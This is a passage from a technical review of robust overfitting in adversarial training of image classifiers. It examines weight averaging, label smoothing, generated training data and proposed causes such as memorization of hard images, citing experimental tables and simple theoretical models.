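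Rebuffi and colleagues give the same explanation for their runs without extra data. After the learning rate dropped, the averaged network also lost robust accuracy, but more slowly than the current network.

The average's lag behind the current weights can explain only a little of this softening. If the weights drift steadily in one direction, the lag is about $1/(1-\tau)$ steps. At the decay rate of 0.999 that Rebuffi and colleagues used, this is about 10 epochs, whereas the decline lasted for the final third of a 400-epoch run. Most of the benefit must come from combining several recent networks.

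Weight averaging can also reduce robust overfitting only slightly. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. Between the early-stopped checkpoint and the last one, robust error under AutoAttack rose from 54.6% to 62.8% without averaging and from 53.0% to 60.0% with averaging. Averaging cut the rise from 8.2 points to 7.0, but they tested on only 1,000 images, so the 1.2-point difference could be noise.

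Averaging works much better against catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse in robustness that can occur when a network trains against a single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the averaged weights stay robust throughout the collapse, and that resetting the network to them whenever robustness on held-out images dropped prevented the collapse in every run. The same reset would probably do less for robust overfitting, where the decline lasts for hundreds of epochs and the averaged weights lose robustness too.

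### When averaging helps most

Rebuffi and colleagues proposed that weight averaging helps most when successive checkpoints stay equally robust. Including a worse checkpoint should cancel some of the benefit. If this is right, anything that prevents robust overfitting should also make averaging more useful.

The first comparison was between training runs with and without 500,000 extra photographs. Averaging improved robustness without the photographs, but the averaged network's robustness still declined during training. When the photographs were added, the current network's robustness held steady, and the averaged network was even more robust.

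They then tested the idea using data augmentation, with no extra images. They compared the standard method, which shifts each image by a few pixels, with Cutout, MixUp and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image onto another. The table compares early-stopped WRN-28-10 networks, so the gains do not come from avoiding a decline late in training.

| Augmentation | Does robustness fall late without averaging? | Gain from averaging |
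|---|---|---|
| Standard shifts | yes | 0.8 points |
| Cutout | yes | 2.1 points |
| CutMix | no | 3.1 points |
| MixUp | no | up to 5.8 points |

The two methods that prevent the fall in robust accuracy gain the most from weight averaging, as the hypothesis predicts. Comparing CutMix with standard shifts is most informative, because their best checkpoints are about equally robust without averaging. MixUp is less robust without averaging, so it has more room to improve.

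One result does not fit the hypothesis so well. With no augmentation, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.3% to 49.7%, a larger gain than in any row of the table. A network that sees exactly the same images every epoch presumably overfits at least as badly as one trained with shifted images, so the gain should be small under the hypothesis. Averaging may also help more when the network is already weak.

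Rebuffi and colleagues also varied the decay rate, where a higher rate averages over more of training. With CutMix, raising the rate always helped, up to the highest they tried (0.999). With standard shifts, the best rate was 0.9925, and longer averages included too many networks whose performance had already declined. This supports the hypothesis, but the table slightly understates how well standard shifts can do, since those results use a rate of 0.999.

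The hypothesis also suggests using a longer memory with extra data, because the checkpoints stay equally good. Rebuffi and colleagues did the opposite in their main experiments, using a decay rate of 0.999 without extra data (about 10 epochs at their batch size) and 0.995 with it (about 4 epochs). The averaging in their runs with generated data may therefore have been shorter than ideal.

Weight averaging can help even when the average is very short. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) used a decay rate of 0.995 with batches of 128, so the average covered only half an epoch. With no extra data, this average raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the selected checkpoint on all three datasets.

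| Dataset | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% → 49.9% | 52.1% → 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.0% → 26.3% | 28.5% → 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 18.1% → 19.3% | 20.8% → 22.8% |

### Flatter minima

One of the two main explanations for why averaging improves robustness concerns the shape of the loss surface, meaning how the loss changes as the weights change. The weights that minimize the loss on training images are slightly different from the best ones for test images. This mismatch matters little in a flat region, where nearby weights give nearly the same loss, but it can raise the test loss a lot in a sharp one. Training tends to bounce around a low region, and an average of the points it visits should land nearer the middle.

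Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (2021), combined weight averaging with softened labels to reduce robust overfitting. They argued that averaging flattens the loss surface and so narrows the robust generalization gap.

Stutz and colleagues measured flatness directly. Write $L(w)$ for the loss under attack with weights $w$, and $\nu$ for a random change to the weights. Their average-case measure is

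$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[L(w+\nu)\big] - L(w)$$

Lower values mean a flatter surface. The change in each layer can be up to half the size of that layer's weights, and the attack starts over for each changed network. A second, worst-case measure searches for the most damaging change within a much smaller limit.

Average-case flatness was closely related to loss under attack, with a correlation of 0.85 across all the networks, and the loss surface became sharper as robust overfitting set in. But weight averaging barely changed the measured flatness at the end of training.

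| Training | Average-case | Worst-case | Rise in robust error from best to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.21 | 6.48 | 8.2 points |
| With weight averaging | 1.28 | 5.98 | 7.0 points |
| With extra unlabelled photographs | 0.32 | 1.20 | 0.0 points |

The averaged network was slightly less flat than the standard one by the average-case measure. This counts against the flatness explanation but does not refute it. The learning rate had fallen a thousandfold by the time of this measurement, so the averaged weights should have been very close to the current ones. Measuring flatness just after the first learning-rate cut would be a better test.

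Flatness is not enough for robustness either. Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flat regions, had the lowest average-case value in the main comparison (0.28), but its final robust error was 58.6%, compared with 48.9% for the network trained with extra photographs.

### An ensemble over time

The other explanation is that weight averaging acts like an ensemble, a group of networks that pool their predictions, but takes less compute. An ensemble can be right where one member is wrong if its members make different mistakes.

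Averaging weights is not the same as averaging predictions, but the two nearly agree if the network's output $f$ is close to linear over the range of weights involved. Suppose the average is $\bar\theta = \sum_k w_k \theta_k$, where the shares $w_k$ add up to 1. Then

$$\sum_k w_k f(\theta_k) \approx f(\bar\theta) + \nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot\sum_k w_k(\theta_k - \bar\theta) = f(\bar\theta)$$

The last sum is zero by the definition of $\bar\theta$. Rebuffi and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. Local linearity usually describes how the output responds to changes in the image, but this argument needs linearity in the weights.

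In their experiments, three snapshots from one CutMix run without weight averaging had about the same robust accuracy but made different errors, which an ensemble can exploit. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right.

Pooling the predictions of two separately trained networks also improved robust accuracy. With standard shifts, a pair reached 55.7%, compared with 54.4% for one network. With CutMix, a pair reached 56.4%, 3.8 points more than a single CutMix network. A single CutMix network with weight averaging did better than that pair, at 57.5%.

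The ensemble explanation is better supported because it accounts for why it matters that the checkpoints are equally robust and why averaging over only half an epoch helps. Both explanations can be true, though, since networks in the same flat region are also the ones whose weights can safely be averaged.

### The fall stops without averaging

The key control is the comparison of three generators by Rebuffi and colleagues, who tracked the current weights instead of the average. With DDPM images, robust accuracy still held steady. (The main text describes curves both with and without averaging, but according to the figure's caption averaging was off.)

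Real photographs gave the same result without weight averaging, both in the run by Rebuffi and colleagues and in the experiments by Stutz and colleagues. In the Stutz experiments, robust error was 48.9% at both the early-stopped checkpoint and the last one.

Extra data can therefore stop the fall in robustness without weight averaging. But for diffusion images, the only evidence without averaging is a single curve, from one architecture and one pool size. It cannot show whether the smallest pool that stops the fall would be the same size without averaging, or whether robustness would hold for thousands of epochs.

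### Results without a control

Wang and colleagues report no runs without weight averaging, so neither their threshold of 200,000 to 500,000 images nor their 2,400-epoch result has a direct control. Their learning-rate schedule makes this less of a problem, because the rate is close to zero by the end of training. On a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the learning rate 2 epochs before the end of a 400-epoch run is about 0.006% of its starting value, and 8 epochs before the end of the 2,400-epoch run it is about 0.003%.

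Near the end of training, the weights hardly move over the period that the average covers, so the averaged and current networks should be almost identical at the last checkpoint. Switching averaging off would then barely change the final accuracies, either with plenty of generated data, where results are steady, or without any, where accuracy falls by 9 points. Averaging would matter more in the middle of training, when the learning rate is high. Without it, the best checkpoint of an overfitting run would probably be somewhat less robust, which would make the measured drop from best to last checkpoint smaller.

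This argument depends on the schedule and has not been tested. It also does not apply to methods in which the average influences training. For example, Wu, Wang and Chen use the averaged network to produce softer training labels. On CIFAR-100, they added 1 million DDPM images and raised robust accuracy from 28.5% to 29.6% with a small network and from 31.6% to 32.2% with a WRN-34-10, but they did not repeat those runs without the average.

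No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have switched averaging off while training on diffusion images. The closest is *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025), which instead compresses CIFAR-10 into ten synthetic images per class that can still train a robust classifier. The method optimizes these images so that training on them reproduces the path a network's weights take during adversarial training. Without averaging, that path fluctuated too quickly for the images to match, and performance dropped severely. Decay rates of 0.99 and 0.999 worked about equally well, but 0.9999, which averages over roughly 10,000 steps, made the results worse.

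Ordinary averaging does not affect training, so a single long run with generated data could provide both curves for the missing control. The only extra computation would be testing the current weights alongside the averaged ones.

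## What does label smoothing add?

Label smoothing adds about half a percentage point of robust accuracy when a network trains with 1 million generated images. Without extra data, smoothing can make the drop in robustness late in training much smaller, and more elaborate ways of softening the labels nearly stop it. Wang and colleagues used smoothing throughout their main experiments, so their results don't show how much generated data a network would need without it.

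### Hard and soft labels

An ordinary training label is "hard", meaning that it gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a fraction $r$ of that probability and spreads it equally over all $K$ classes. Li, Yu and colleagues, in *Soften to Defend* (2024), write the new target as

$$y_{\text{smooth}} = (1-r)\,y_{\text{hard}} + \frac{r}{K}\,\mathbf{1}$$

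where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of $K$ ones. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so smoothing of 0.1 gives the correct class $0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91$ and each of the other nine 0.01.

Label smoothing changes the loss on images the network already classifies correctly. A classifier gives each class a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises above the others. With smoothing of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 0.91, which puts its score $\ln(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$ above the rest, and any further confidence raises the loss.

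### Why soft labels suit attacked images

In adversarial training, the attacked copy of an image keeps the original's label. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this label may no longer fit. Suppose an attack makes a group of cat photographs ambiguous, so that each has a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being something else. Labelling them all "cat" with full confidence is then like mislabelling about 10% of them, and a network that trains for long enough can memorize those errors. A softer label assigns some probability to the other classes to reflect the ambiguity.

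A figure of 10% is not far-fetched, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at about 90%.

Generated images can also have wrong labels from the start. Smoothing of 0.1 gives the same average loss as replacing 10% of the labels with random ones, redrawn each time the network sees an image. One in ten of those random labels is correct by chance, so this amounts to assuming that 9% of labels are wrong. The classifiers that label generated CIFAR-10 images are wrong on about 4% of real test images, so smoothing of 0.1 should be more than enough if their error rate on generated images is similar.

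Stutz and colleagues found that replacing more than 30% of labels with random ones was very effective at preventing robust overfitting. This can be true even if wrong labels cause the problem. If the random labels change on every pass, the network has no fixed errors to memorize, and the noise acts much like label smoothing.

### Labels from the network's own predictions

Plain label smoothing gives all wrong classes the same probability, but an attacked image of a cat is more likely to resemble a dog than a truck. Self-distillation uses a network's own predictions to estimate these similarities. A "teacher" with the same architecture predicts class probabilities for each image, and training mixes these with the hard label.

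The version that Chen and colleagues combined with weight averaging needs two teachers trained in advance, one ordinary and one robust. Dong and colleagues used only a robust teacher and the target

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \lambda\, \mathrm{softmax}(z/T) + (1-\lambda)\, y_{\text{hard}}$$

Here $z$ is the teacher's list of scores for the attacked image. The temperature $T$ controls how even the probabilities are, and $\lambda$ controls the teacher's weight in the target. Dong and colleagues chose the values of $T$ and $\lambda$ that gave the best predictions of the labels of attacked held-out images.

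Two later methods need no teacher trained in advance. In the annealing method of Wu, Wang and Chen, the teacher is a running average of the network's weights. The teacher's predictions count more toward the target as training goes on, but less for images it gets wrong. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.5 and the true class, "dog", 0.3, the method lowers the teacher's weight, $\lambda$, by the difference of 0.2. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.7, the target for "dog" becomes $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65$, so the true class still has the highest probability. Li and colleagues instead average the network's past predictions, combining those for the clean and attacked versions of each image.

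The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 without extra data. All the results are for ResNet-18 networks under AutoAttack, in percent, with drops in percentage points. (The drops listed by Li and colleagues seem to come from unrounded accuracies.)

| Experiment | Labels | Best | Last | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | hard | 47.35 | 41.42 | 5.93 |
| | self-distillation, $T=2$, $\lambda=0.5$ | 48.76 | 46.33 | 2.43 |
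| | self-distillation, tuned $T$ and $\lambda$ | 49.05 | 48.80 | 0.25 |
| Wu, Wang and Chen | hard | 48.81 | 43.19 | 5.62 |
| | annealed self-distillation | 50.38 | 47.18 | 3.20 |
| Li and colleagues | hard | 47.7 | 40.2 | 7.5 |
| | plain smoothing of 0.2 | 48.4 | 44.6 | 3.9 |
| | averaged past predictions | 51.2 | 50.2 | 1.0 |
| | Chen and colleagues' method | 49.3 | 49.4 | −0.1 |

Plain smoothing removed about half of the drop, and the best self-distillation methods removed nearly all of it. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the hyperparameters. Dong and colleagues cut the drop from 2.43 points to 0.25 just by changing $T$ from 2 to 1.47 and $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.8. With tuned values, the drop also fell from 5.04 to 0.12 points on CIFAR-100 and disappeared on TinyImageNet.

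Chen and colleagues' method also averages weights, so its result does not isolate the effect of the labels. Li and colleagues also list a drop of 0.3 for Dong and colleagues' method, but they probably did not repeat the experiment independently. The robust accuracies they list match the tuned version in the original paper after rounding, while the clean accuracies match the untuned version, so they seem to have copied figures from two different rows.

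Soft labels can therefore nearly stop robust overfitting without any generated images, at least in runs of ordinary length. But they raise the best robust accuracy much less than generated images do. The tuned labels added 1.7 points to the best checkpoint, while 1 million generated images added 9.0 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used a larger network.

### Half a point with 1 million generated images

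Wang and colleagues tested five levels of smoothing on a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with 1 million generated images.

| Smoothing | Target for the labelled class | Clean accuracy | PGD-40 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90.40% | 64.32% | 62.83% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 91.12% | 64.61% | 63.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 91.23% | 64.38% | 63.27% |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 91.06% | 64.35% | 63.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 90.82% | 64.15% | 62.87% |

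Label smoothing of 0.1 raised robust accuracy by 0.52 points and clean accuracy by 0.72. The robust gain is about four times the 0.12-point spread between repeated runs, so it is probably real. The 0.08-point difference between smoothing of 0.1 and 0.2 could easily be chance. Smoothing of 0.4 gave almost no robust gain.

Too much softening also reduces accuracy when the labels come from the network itself. When Li and colleagues raised the weight on the network's predictions from 0.2 to 0.8, robust accuracy fell from 54.9% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1%.

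The gain is small partly because Wang and colleagues trained with TRADES, which already uses the network's prediction for the clean image as a soft target for the attacked one. Wu, Wang and Chen give this explanation for a similar result without extra data. Their soft labels raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.57 points with plain adversarial training, 0.92 with TRADES, and only 0.18 with TRADES and weight averaging, the combination that Wang and colleagues used.

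Wrong labels probably explain little of the gain, because the 1 million images were those an ordinary classifier had scored highest. Smoothing might help more with the larger, unfiltered pools, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### What the comparison leaves open

The smoothing experiment gives one accuracy per setting and does not compare the best and last checkpoints, so it measures a gain in robustness but not an effect on robust overfitting. With smoothing of 0.1, a pool of 1 million images already leaves no measurable drop from the best checkpoint to the last, so there was no drop left for smoothing to reduce. It is unknown whether a drop would appear with hard labels.

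Label smoothing alone was not enough to prevent robust overfitting, since the run without generated data still lost 9 points. Smoothing may have reduced that loss, as it did for Li and colleagues, but there is no run with hard labels for comparison.

If label smoothing slows robust overfitting in this set-up, a network trained with hard labels might need more than the 200,000 to 500,000 generated images that were enough with smoothing. The most useful test would repeat the 200,000-image run with hard labels. That run still had a drop of about a point, so any effect of smoothing on overfitting should be visible.

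Only one of the self-distillation methods has results with generated data, from Wu, Wang and Chen's CIFAR-100 runs. Their small network reached 29.6%, 1.1 points more than Rebuffi and colleagues got with a similar network and the same kind of images. But the newer recipe probably also included adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights, so the labels may not account for the whole gain. Again, there are no best-to-last figures.

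### Did the 2021 experiments use smoothing?

If Rebuffi and colleagues used hard labels in the run where diffusion images kept robustness steady, the remedy does not depend on smoothing.

It is unclear whether Gowal and colleagues or Rebuffi and colleagues used label smoothing. Neither group's published training objective includes it, but such formulas often leave out details. Wang and colleagues also omit smoothing from their written objective, although they used it throughout.

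The evidence from real photographs is better. Stutz and colleagues tested label smoothing and extra photographs separately, and with the extra photographs, robust accuracy did not drop between the best and last checkpoints. Extra data can therefore prevent the drop without smoothing, and diffusion images probably can too, though the amount needed may differ.

### Does smoothing only hide the gradients?

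Wu, Wang and Chen warn that too much label smoothing can cause gradient masking, in which a defence appears robust because it makes gradients useless to an attacker, even though damaging perturbations still exist. Wang and colleagues note that label smoothing in ordinary training does not stop attacks designed to get around it.

A gain that shrinks under a stronger attack is one warning sign. The table shows how much label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients.

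| Comparison with hard labels | Gain under PGD | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, smoothing of 0.2, best checkpoint | 3.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Li and colleagues, smoothing of 0.2, last checkpoint | 7.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Wang and colleagues, smoothing of 0.1, 1M generated images | 0.29 points | 0.52 points |

Without extra data, most of the gain at the best checkpoint disappeared under AutoAttack. PGD results alone would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of smoothing. However, the gain at the last checkpoint was still 4.4 points under AutoAttack, so the smaller late decline is at least partly real.

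With generated data, the gain from label smoothing was larger under AutoAttack than under PGD, whereas gradient masking should produce the opposite. Smoothing also could not have weakened the attack used in training, because the TRADES attack does not use the label.

Researchers have checked the stronger methods in other ways. Chen and colleagues ruled out gradient masking by attacking their networks with perturbations computed on other networks, which avoids relying on the defended network's gradients. Wu, Wang and Chen raised the perturbation bound and saw robust accuracy fall steadily to zero, as it should if the gradients are useful. Accuracy also stopped falling after about 16 attack steps, so longer attacks found no further weaknesses.

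With generated data, smoothing added only half a point, so masking could account for no more than that. The network trained with generated data and hard labels reached 62.8% under AutoAttack, 8.5 points more than the best checkpoint trained with smoothing but no generated images.

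## Why would more images prevent robust overfitting?

Researchers have proposed at least five causes of robust overfitting: too little data, memorization of hard images, wrong labels on attacked images, the loss of features that classes share, and cuts to the learning rate. Memorization has the most direct evidence. Most studies of these causes did not use generated images in training, so applying their explanations to generated data is largely inference.

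### Too few images for a harder task

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared ordinary and robust learning in a simple model with two classes. Each "image" is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\mu$ is the signal, and $z$ is random noise. A simple classifier multiplies each training image by its label and averages the results:

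$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

It then predicts the sign of the score $\hat\theta \cdot x$. With $n$ images, each entry of $\hat\theta$ contains a random error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. On a clean image these errors mostly cancel. But an attack that can change each number in the image by $\epsilon$ can shift them all in the harmful direction at once, which lowers the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |\hat\theta_i|$.

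If every entry of $\mu$ is 1, the signal survives the attack only when $\epsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is below about 1, so $n$ must be at least about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. Schmidt and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, a noise level at which one image is enough for ordinary classification. The number of images needed for robust classification then grows with $\sqrt{d}$. They also proved that no other learning method could do much better.

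A CIFAR-10 image contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and $\sqrt{3{,}072}$ is about 55. The next table gives the accuracies calculated from this model with $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d}$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 47% |
| 55 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The factor of 55 belongs to this model and does not predict how many photographs a real network needs.

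Carmon and colleagues showed that the extra images in this model don't need true labels. The classifier built from one image labels 84% of new images correctly. Each wrong label cancels a right one, leaving about 68% of the signal, but the random errors still shrink as more images are added.

More data does not always help, even in simple models. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, proved that extra data makes a linear classifier worse on clean images if the attack used in training is strong enough. In a related paper with Zhang, they proved that extra data can widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers. CIFAR-10 does not seem to be such a case, since adding 20 million generated images raised clean accuracy from about 84% to 91%.

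A shortage of data can explain why generated images raise the best robust accuracy, but it explains less well why that accuracy falls late in training. The averaging classifier computes its answer in one step, so it has no later epochs in which to get worse. Training on fewer images can even help, as the pruning experiments below show.

A newer theorem connects the amount of data to what happens when a network fits its training set completely. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified transformer trained on $N$ images, each with one patch of signal and several of noise. Their signal-to-noise ratio is $\mathrm{SNR} = \|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt{d})$. If $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large enough and the attack size $\tau$ is moderate, the network can reach almost zero loss on attacked training images and still satisfy

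$$\text{robust test error} \le \exp\!\Big(-C\, d\; \mathrm{SNR}^2 \big(1 - \tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. Enough data would then make memorization harmless. But the proof needs $d$ to grow at least as fast as $N^2$. For 50,000 images, $N^2$ is 2.5 billion, whereas CIFAR-10 has a $d$ of 3,072, and adding images makes the mismatch worse. The theorem shows that a permanent cure is possible in principle, but it gives little reason to expect one on CIFAR-10.

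### Memorizing the hardest images

For *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, researchers trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds. At their best checkpoints, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 training images under attack. The researchers call these images "robustly unlearnable".

They then shuffled the labels of these images and trained a new network. The labels were now meaningless, but the network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the images, so it must have memorized them. Robust test accuracy followed almost the same curve as with the correct labels, including the late fall. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did much more damage.

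This suggests that the network gains little robustness from the unlearnable images even when their labels are correct. The proposed mechanism has three steps:

1. The network learns features that work for most images, and the loss on those images becomes small.
2. Most of the remaining loss comes from the unlearnable images. The network lowers it by fitting details peculiar to each one.
3. An attack on a new image can exploit the network's response to those details.

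The changes on test images fit this account. About 10% of test images were classified correctly under attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still got more than 95% of these images right, so for most of them, a small perturbation was now enough to change a correct answer.

The researchers also proved a version of this for a two-layer network that cannot represent one of the useful features. If every training image can be learned without that feature, robust test error approaches zero. If a few images require it, the network memorizes noise and its robust error is at least about one half. This proof also requires $d$ to be roughly $N^2$ or more.

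Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then removed either the easiest or the hardest 10,000.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the easiest 10,000 | 87.27% | 49.71% |
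| Without the hardest 10,000 | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing hard images made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. Robustness stopped improving after about 20% of the training set was removed, so not every hard image is harmful. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the labels of the hardest 5,000 images, robust test accuracy hardly changed, as in the experiment with unlearnable images.

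They also trained one network with the hardest 5,000 images and another without them. Robust accuracy on those images reached up to 100% for the first network and was 0% for the second. The 0% is partly a result of selecting images that networks tend to get wrong, so the jump to 100% is better evidence of memorization.

The number of unlearnable images does not determine how severe the overfitting is. Every WRN-34-10 network failed on the same 1,559 images, less than a third as many as for ResNet-18. Yet *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a best-to-last drop of 6.1 points for WRN-34-10 and 5.2 for a similar ResNet-18. A larger network may memorize its few unlearnable images more thoroughly.

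If memorization causes robust overfitting, generated images could help by making training images harder to memorize. For WRN-28-10, the 1,697 unlearnable images make up 3.4% of an ordinary batch but only 1% when 70% of the batch is generated. Some generated images will be unlearnable too, but in a large pool the network sees each one too rarely to memorize it easily. This fits the earlier finding that robust accuracy on training images falls as the pool grows.

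The protection does not seem to pass from one network to another through soft labels. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, students trained only on real images, using soft labels from a teacher that had trained on 100 million diffusion images. The teacher was very confident about the unlearnable images, and its students lost an average of 7.2 points between their best and last checkpoints. Students of a less confident teacher lost 0.5 points.

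### Wrong labels on attacked images

Fitting every label could do harm if, as Dong and colleagues argue, attacks make some of the labels wrong. They proved a lower limit on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$, that attacks create. Its main term is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{s}{L}$$

Here $q$ is the average probability that the labelled class is correct before the attack. As the image changes, $s$ describes how sharply that probability curves, and $L$ describes how quickly it changes. The full limit also subtracts terms for large perturbations and small samples. Stronger attacks and more ambiguous images should therefore create more label noise.

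Two experiments support this. In one, Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 images once and trained an ordinary classifier on the results, without updating the perturbations during training. The classifier clearly overfitted when the perturbations were 16/255, twice the usual bound, but not when they were replaced with random noise as large as 80/255. In the other, they used normal adversarial training but kept only the images that a group of networks classified most confidently, and the overfitting faded.

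*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) also reports that, on a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten-digit dataset, networks that fitted wrong labels became easier to attack as the share of those labels grew. The effect was clearer in a separate experiment, where error under attack rose sharply with the share of wrong labels while clean error rose much more slowly. Fitting a few wrong labels may therefore damage robustness well before it noticeably reduces clean accuracy.

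*Does Order Matter* gives a theoretical reason why more images would not make it safe to fit noisy labels. Let $v$ be the variance in the labels that no classifier can predict, and $R$ the average squared error on clean training images. If the classifier's output changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input, an attack of size $\rho$ gives

$$\text{gap in robust loss} \ge v - \big(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\big)^2$$

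Suppose the labels are $+1$ or $-1$ and 10% are wrong, so $v = 0.36$. A classifier with $R = 0.04$ and $L\rho = 0.1$ must have a gap of at least 0.27. The number of images does not appear in the formula. More images can help by making it harder to push $R$ below the noise level, but the same minimum gap applies to any classifier that reaches these values.

Attacks should distort generated images too, so adding more of them would not eliminate wrong labels. The benefit would come from repeating each error less often, and perhaps from choosing generated images that are clearer than the real ones. Label noise also can't explain all the unlearnable images. Larger networks learn many of them robustly, which suggests that most of their labels are right.

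### Features that classes share

Cars and trucks both have wheels, so recognizing wheels helps a network separate them from cats and birds. Wei and colleagues argue that robust overfitting occurs when a network stops using features that classes share. Wheels also raise the score for "truck" when the image shows a car, so once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that belong to only one class.

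To measure this, they recorded how much each internal feature contributed to the score for the correct class, then averaged these contributions over the attacked test images in each class. They compared every pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of contributions have the same pattern and 0 when they have nothing in common. Their index adds up the positive similarities. The table shows the index for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy in brackets.

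| Checkpoint | Trained with a bound of 8/255 | Bound of 12/255 | Bound of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Best | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

Within each run, the index fell along with robust accuracy after the best checkpoint. But the last checkpoint was more robust than the one at epoch 10 despite using fewer shared features, so the index alone doesn't determine robustness. The loss of shared features could also be a side effect of memorization, because details specific to one image are unlikely to help with another class.

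Wei and colleagues proved that a simple three-class model stops using shared features when the attack is strong enough, even though keeping them would improve robust accuracy. The proof averages the loss over the whole data distribution, as if the supply of images were unlimited, so taken literally it implies that generated images would not help. Their informal argument is more favourable to generated data, because a large pool keeps the training loss high and so makes the network less likely to drop shared features, but they did not test this.

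### A lower learning rate

Robust overfitting often starts just after a cut in the learning rate. Wang, Li and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game in which the network tries to fit the images and the attacker tries to stop it. At a high learning rate the two stay in balance. A cut lets the network fit finer details, and the attacker is then too weak to counter it.

In their experiments, the decline began whenever they cut the learning rate and did not appear if they left it alone. Larger cuts caused more overfitting. They also saved attacked training images that a network had misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. The network classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly without a cut, but most of them after one.

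They suggest that this kind of fitting creates new weaknesses. Suppose an attack adds faint dog-like patterns to a photograph of a cat. If the network memorizes the altered image as "cat", it may start to treat those patterns as evidence of a cat. An attacker can then use them to make the network mistake a real dog for a cat. Consistent with this explanation, when the network had mistaken one class for another on training images, it became more likely to make the reverse mistake on test images.

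Restoring the balance can allow longer training without generated images. Wang, Li and colleagues cut the learning rate by less and penalized the network when its predictions differed from those made with its averaged weights. Combined with CutMix, this gave a final robust accuracy of 50.2% after 200 epochs and 51.3% after 500.

But robust overfitting can happen without a cut in the learning rate. Dong and colleagues saw it at a fixed rate, and in the runs on SVHN and with cosine schedules described earlier, robust accuracy began to decline before the rate had fallen much. Wang, Li and colleagues trained most of their networks for only 200 epochs, so a decline at a fixed rate might have appeared later. A cut also doesn't always cause overfitting. When Rebuffi and colleagues added diffusion images, robust accuracy held steady after a tenfold cut. Lowering the learning rate probably speeds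 up memorization, and generated images give the network more to memorize.

### How can images without new information help?

A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 knows only the 50,000 training images. Write $W$ for the facts about real photographs that a classifier needs, $T$ for the training set, and $G$ for the generated images. Since $G$ depends only on $T$ and random numbers, information theory gives

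$$I(W;G) \le I(W;T)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Generated images cannot reveal anything about the world that was not already in the training set.

Suppose that, in the two-class model, a generator estimates the signal from $n$ real images and then produces a billion new ones. Averaging the new images recovers the generator's estimate, which is the same $\hat\theta$ that the classifier could have computed from the real images, so the generated images add nothing. The result of Carmon and colleagues does not apply here, because their extra images came from the true distribution.

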